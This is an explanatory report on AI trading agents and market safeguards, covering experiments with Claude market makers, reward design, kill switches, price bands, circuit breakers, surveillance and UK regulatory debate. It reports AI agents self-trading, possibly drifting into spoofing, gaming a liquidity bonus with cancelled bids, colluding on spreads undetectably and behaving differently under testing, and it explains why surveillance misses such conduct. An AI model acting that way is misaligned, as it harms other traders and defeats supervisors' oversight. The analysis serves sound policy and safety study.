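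Nandi and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the instructions of two Claude models acting as market makers. Without any filter, Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, and the reminder reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. For Haiku, the reminder had no detectable benefit but reduced the quantity it both bought and sold by 2.8 lots, from around 13.

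Neither experiment shows whether instructions prevent manipulation. Luo and colleagues gave their traders mostly numerical rules, and every alert in the market-making sessions was for self-trading, which a simple filter can block. There is some evidence that training can itself restrain a model. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule that would evade surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds. But that request was openly illegitimate, and an agent told to make money might drift into spoofing without receiving any request it would know to refuse.

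### Could a reward put a price on liquidity?

Even a perfectly law-abiding market maker may leave during a crisis. A designer could try to include the harm this does in the reward:

r′ = profit − κ × cost to other traders

In the earlier example, where leaving saved the agent $10 and cost a seller $500, charging the agent just over 2% of the seller's loss would make it stay.

Since nobody can measure that loss directly on a live exchange, a designer might instead give the agent a bonus for the quantity it offers to trade near the market price. That could encourage spoofing, because a large bid would earn the bonus even if the agent always cancelled it before it traded. A bonus for shares the agent bought would be harder to exploit, but would also encourage it to build up a large, risky inventory in a falling market.

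A language-model agent could be adjusted by rewording its prompt. Ouyang and Sui suggest that prompts based on behavioural finance could stabilise markets, but they leave open whether this would work where people trade alongside AI agents.

Rules against manipulation can reduce liquidity. In Nandi and colleagues' experiment, the stricter of two filters cut the quantity that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of the filter's 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many price levels the agent could use at once. Spoofers often spread false orders over several levels, but honest market makers also quote at several. In *SolarChain-Eval* (2026), a test of learning agents in a simulated energy market, the agent with the highest reward and the fewest violations of physical limits also had the highest slippage, meaning trades took place furthest from the expected price. A developer who counted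 only violations could approve an agent that made trading more expensive for everyone else.

Even with a good measure of liquidity, a trading firm would need a reason to include it in its agent's reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) includes spreads and depth in the objective of a program that an exchange, rather than a trading firm, uses to match buyers with sellers. An exchange has a commercial reason to care about liquidity because it earns money when people trade. A trading firm would bear the whole cost of staying in a falling market, while much of the benefit would go to other traders, including competitors. If its agent stayed in the market holding 1,000 shares and the price fell another 50 cents, the firm would lose $500. Few firms would choose such a reward unless an exchange or a customer paid them to, or the law required it of their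 competitors too.

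## Can firms, exchanges and supervisors stop a failure in time?

Firms, exchanges and supervisors can usually stop a program that floods the market with orders, and they can interrupt a fast fall in prices. They are much worse at catching spoofing, and hardly any existing control would detect collusion, because colluding agents send ordinary orders at ordinary prices.

The table follows an order outward from the firm that sends it and shows which failures each control can catch.

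| Control | Runaway orders | Price spiral | Spoofing | Slow collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Firm's limits on price, size and position | Yes | Only the firm's own part in it | Rarely | No |
| Kill switch | Yes, if someone uses it quickly | Can help or harm | Only once someone has noticed | Only once someone has noticed |
| Price bands and pauses for one share | Limit the damage | Yes, if the fall is fast | No | No |
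| Market-wide halt | No, unless the whole market falls | Yes, after a large fall | No | No |
| Surveillance after the trade | Too late | Too late | Yes, often years later | Occasionally |

### Testing before the first order

The EU has the most detailed testing rules, which have applied since 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. Every year the firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

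The volume test checks whether the computers can handle the load, which matters for runaway orders, but it reveals little about strategy. An agent could process twice the usual number of messages without error and still sell into a market with no buyers.

If an agent keeps learning after launch, the program that is trading is no longer exactly the one the firm tested. It is unclear how many small adjustments add up to a "substantial update". A firm can avoid the question by freezing the agent when it goes live and testing each new version, but the agent then adapts more slowly.

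Breeden's June 2026 speech also raised the possibility that language models may behave differently when they are being tested. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants testing before and after deployment. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he expects models to behave unexpectedly and regards this as a reason to test them rather than a sign that testing has failed. That seems right for mistakes a firm can survive. It is less reassuring for a fault that appears only in a crisis, because the firm would discover it while it was already causing damage.

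### Limits inside the firm

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own. EU rules also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages an algorithm sends.

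Each check catches a different mistake. Suppose a firm allows at most 10,000 shares per order, prices within 3% of the last trade, and a total position of $5 million. A faulty agent sends ten orders a second, each to buy 500 shares at $100. Every order is worth $50,000 and passes the first two checks. If all the orders trade, the position limit stops the agent after 100 orders, or ten seconds.

The same agent could lose money indefinitely by repeatedly buying at $100.01 and immediately selling at $99.99. Its position would never grow, but a thousand such round trips of 500 shares would cost $10,000. To catch this, the firm needs a limit on losses or on repeated trades as well.

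The American rule applies to the broker, so it also covers orders from a private investor's AI agent that trades shares through that broker. It doesn't cover an agent that trades on an overseas cryptocurrency exchange.

These limits do little about spoofing. A false bid for 1,000 shares is well within a limit of 10,000, and it leaves no position when the agent cancels it. A strict cap on messages might slow a spoofer, but it would also stop honest market makers from updating their quotes.

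### What a kill switch leaves behind

EU rules require firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange where they trade. Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. That is a long time for a trading program. When Knight Capital's system failed in 2012, it made an average of more than 7,000 trades every five seconds.

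Someone then has to decide whether to switch the agent off. Stopping a profitable agent because of a false alarm costs money, so staff may hesitate, especially if they can't tell whether a neural network is malfunctioning or has found a good trade. A firm can avoid this hesitation by having agents switch off automatically above a certain loss, but this will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly.

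A kill switch stops an agent from trading but doesn't close the positions it has already taken. If a market-making agent holds 4,000 contracts when the firm switches it off, the firm still owns them but no longer has the program that was supposed to manage them. A person or a simpler algorithm must then sell the contracts, perhaps in a falling market.

### Price bands and pauses for a single share

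If a firm fails to stop a bad order, the exchange's limits are the next safeguard. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges introduced "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades in a share outside a band around its average trade price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% in each direction for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 and other large companies, and 10% for most other shares above $3. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for the large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

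When the average price of a large company's shares is $100, no trade can take place below $95. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010. They are less useful against a slower fall, because the reference price is an average that falls too. If a share loses 1% a minute and trading is spread evenly, its price stays about 2.5% to 3.5% below the reference price and never reaches the edge of the band. After an hour, the share has lost 45% of its value without triggering a trading pause.

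The bands also applied only during normal trading hours, so they did not stop the after-hours jump in Lyft's shares that followed its typographical error in February 2024.

None of these safeguards catches spoofing or collusion, because both move prices too little. In the round of copper trading described in the *Coscia* case, the price moved by about 0.015%. If colluding market makers charge a spread of 3 cents instead of 2 on a $100 share, the bid and the ask each move by half a cent, or 0.005%. A 5% band is triggered only by a move a thousand times larger than that. Exchanges can't fix this by narrowing the bands, since ordinary news moves prices much further than either kind of misconduct.

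### Market-wide halts

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. These thresholds have applied since 2013, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022.

The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the current rules would have stopped the market that afternoon. The rules in force at the time did not stop it because they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones.

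The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The halts came within the first six minutes of trading on 9, 12 and 16 March, and shortly before 1 p.m. on 18 March. The market never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. On three of the four days, it closed lower than when trading stopped.

A working group of exchanges and other firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. A halt gives people time to check that their systems are working, find money to meet demands from lenders, and decide what they think shares are worth. The closing prices show that it doesn't make people buy when the bad news is real.

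China had a much worse experience with its circuit breaker. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

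China's two thresholds were probably too close together. Once Chinese shares had fallen 5%, a further fall of about 2% closed the market for the day, and anyone who wanted to sell knew it. In the United States, after a 7% fall, shares have to fall another 6.5% to reach the next threshold, which only causes another short pause. But Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell, because they were worried about a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

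### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who fear a trading halt can cause one by selling early, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to sell shares today and the market is already down 6%. If trading stops at 7%, the fund will be stuck for 15 minutes and may face a much lower price afterwards. Selling now is safer, but if many funds do this, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, showing that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

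The evidence is mixed. A 2003 study by Cho and colleagues of daily price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange found that prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but only weakly as they approached the lower one. The clearer effect was therefore in rising prices, and circuit breakers are not meant to prevent a rush to buy.

Hautsch and Horvath studied trading pauses in single shares on Nasdaq in 2019. They found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. A pause can therefore stop a price spiral but leave the market less liquid for a while.

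The American trading halts of March 2020 are a poor test of whether traders rush to trade before a halt. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the market opened, which left no time for a rush. Most of the fall had built up overnight, and the market approached the threshold for a halt gradually only on 18 March.

Learning agents might respond more strongly than people do to a threshold that triggers a trading halt, or they might ignore it. Market-wide halts are so rare that an agent trained on real data would learn almost nothing about them. Pauses in single shares are much more common, and an agent caught in enough of them could learn to sell before the price reaches the threshold. Agents trained on similar data might then all start selling at about the same distance from it.

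### Surveillance after the trade

Surveillance is the main defence against spoofing. EU and British rules require exchanges and firms to look for suspicious orders and report them to the regulator. After the 2010 crash, the SEC ordered American exchanges and brokers to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so that investigators could track orders across exchanges.

The volume of messages makes spoofing hard to police. A market with a billion messages a day has 50 million sequences of 20 messages. Even at the error rate of Byrd's best detector, checking them would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day. If there were ten real spoofing attempts, an investigator would have to check hundreds of innocent traders for each one found. Supervisors therefore tend to concentrate on large or repeated cases, and an agent that spoofs occasionally and on a small scale may never be worth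 investigating.

Collusion can be detected, but it is harder to spot because no single order looks suspicious. In 1994, Christie and Schultz noticed that Nasdaq's market makers, who could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept spreads at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding, market makers in several of the largest shares began to use odd eighths, and their spreads fell by nearly half.

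Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because avoiding certain fractions has no obvious innocent explanation. Learning agents may leave no such clue, so a supervisor would need to know the market makers' costs, as well as have a record of orders, to show that spreads were too wide. Hall warned in 2024 that AI agents might collude in ways that evade detection.

### A stop for faulty AI models

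All these controls were designed for separate programs at separate firms. Breeden asked in her June speech whether markets also need a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

The trading "kill switch" was a question for research, but the press reported it as something closer to a plan. Computer Weekly's headline was *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden did not say what would trigger the switch or who would control it.

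One way to stop a failure could be to halt all trading, as existing circuit breakers do, but with a trigger based on how AI agents are behaving instead of how far prices have fallen. This might stop a spiral earlier. However, somebody would have to recognise the faulty behaviour within minutes, and a false alarm would close the market unnecessarily.

The other design would stop only the agents that use the faulty model and let everyone else continue. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from that model. European exchanges already have to record which of a firm's algorithms was responsible for an order, but not whose language model the algorithm uses. Supervisors would need a register of which model each algorithm uses. A model's supplier could also switch it off, without knowing what positions its customers hold.

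Stopping many agents at once removes their bids as well as their sales. In the thin market from the earlier multiplier example, each 1% fall triggers another $80 million of sales, and an initial sale of $100 million eventually lowers the price by 5%.

Suppose the faulty agents account for half of the follow-on selling but only a fifth of the bids. Without them, a sale of $100 million lowers the price by 1.25% instead of 1%, but each 1% fall prompts $40 million of further sales instead of $80 million. The multiplier drops from 5 to 2, so stopping the agents halves the total fall from 5% to 2.5%.

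Now suppose the agents account for a fifth of the follow-on selling and half of the bids. If the supervisor removes them, the same sale lowers the price by 2%, and each 1% fall still prompts $64 million of sales. Each dollar of selling then leads to another $1.28, so what would have been a 5% fall continues until something else stops it.

Before shutting off particular trading agents, a supervisor would have to know whether they were buying or selling, and that could change within minutes, as it did with the fast traders of 2010, who first bought and then sold. Halting trading for everyone is less precise but may be safer, because it stops the sellers as well as the buyers.

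### What the simulations are for

Breeden linked her question to Project Logos, the Bank of England's simulation project with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the simulation will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It will also examine whether the agents amplify stress and whether interventions can change their behaviour.

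This is the right kind of evidence for a decision about market-wide stops. Logos could show that its portfolio managers all sell the same shares after the same news, but unless it also includes market-making agents, it won't show how many bids would disappear if a supervisor switched those agents off.

Breeden suggested the work could also explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which would address the problem before a stop was needed. The planned output is a proof-of-concept report. Business Quarter described the work as still in progress in late November 2026, and no results had appeared.

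### Parliament's criticism and the response

The Bank of England's interest in these tools followed criticism from Parliament. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and that this exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Its chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident.

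The Bank disagreed. In a letter that the committee published in April, Breeden pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations, Insurance Journal reported. The Bank was studying the danger, but simulations don't stop a trading agent, and neither the letter nor the June speech gave supervisors a new way to intervene.

Commons reports that in October 2025 Hall had told the same committee that the Bank would usually raise a concern with the firms involved first and then speak to regulators. That could work for a danger that builds up over months, such as too many firms relying on one supplier, but it would be of no use in a crash that lasts 13 minutes.

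Bailey returned to the subject on 30 September, writing that testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. He expected that a formal framework might eventually follow. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, presented the article as a call for a kill switch. Bailey was writing about advanced AI in general, including cyber threats, so it isn't clear that he meant a halt to trading.

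In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms still made only limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions. It called for stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority. Business Quarter's account of that assessment does not mention any market-wide mechanism for stopping AI models.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thinks its existing powers are enough for now. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of the powers it already had.

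There is a good case for relying on existing rules that apply to all trading programs. Position limits and price bands stop a runaway program whether a person wrote its strategy or the program learned it. These rules don't need a legal definition of AI, which firms might evade by relabelling their programs and new technology might soon make obsolete. Firms must already test for unintended behaviour, which covers most of what a special rule for learning agents would require. If supervisors find that firms test badly, they can enforce that requirement without waiting for a new rule.

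Breeden was more doubtful. She said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically check everything agents do. Her stronger argument is that most existing rules test whether each firm manages its own models well. A hundred firms could all pass that test and still sell together, because each firm's limits apply only to its own orders.

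The neutral rules therefore look adequate for runaway orders and for sudden falls in a single share. To deal with herding, a supervisor needs information from many firms at once, and to deal with collusion, it needs a way to judge whether spreads are too wide. Supervisors would have to collect data they mostly don't have, but they wouldn't need a rule that singles out AI, since people can herd and collude too.

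In October the Financial Conduct Authority confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, and it told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. Near-miss reports could reveal that agents at several firms had made the same mistake on the same day, before the mistake was large enough to move the market. But the reports will cover only what regulated firms notice, and a firm whose agent was making money from a wide spread would see good results and no reason to report them.
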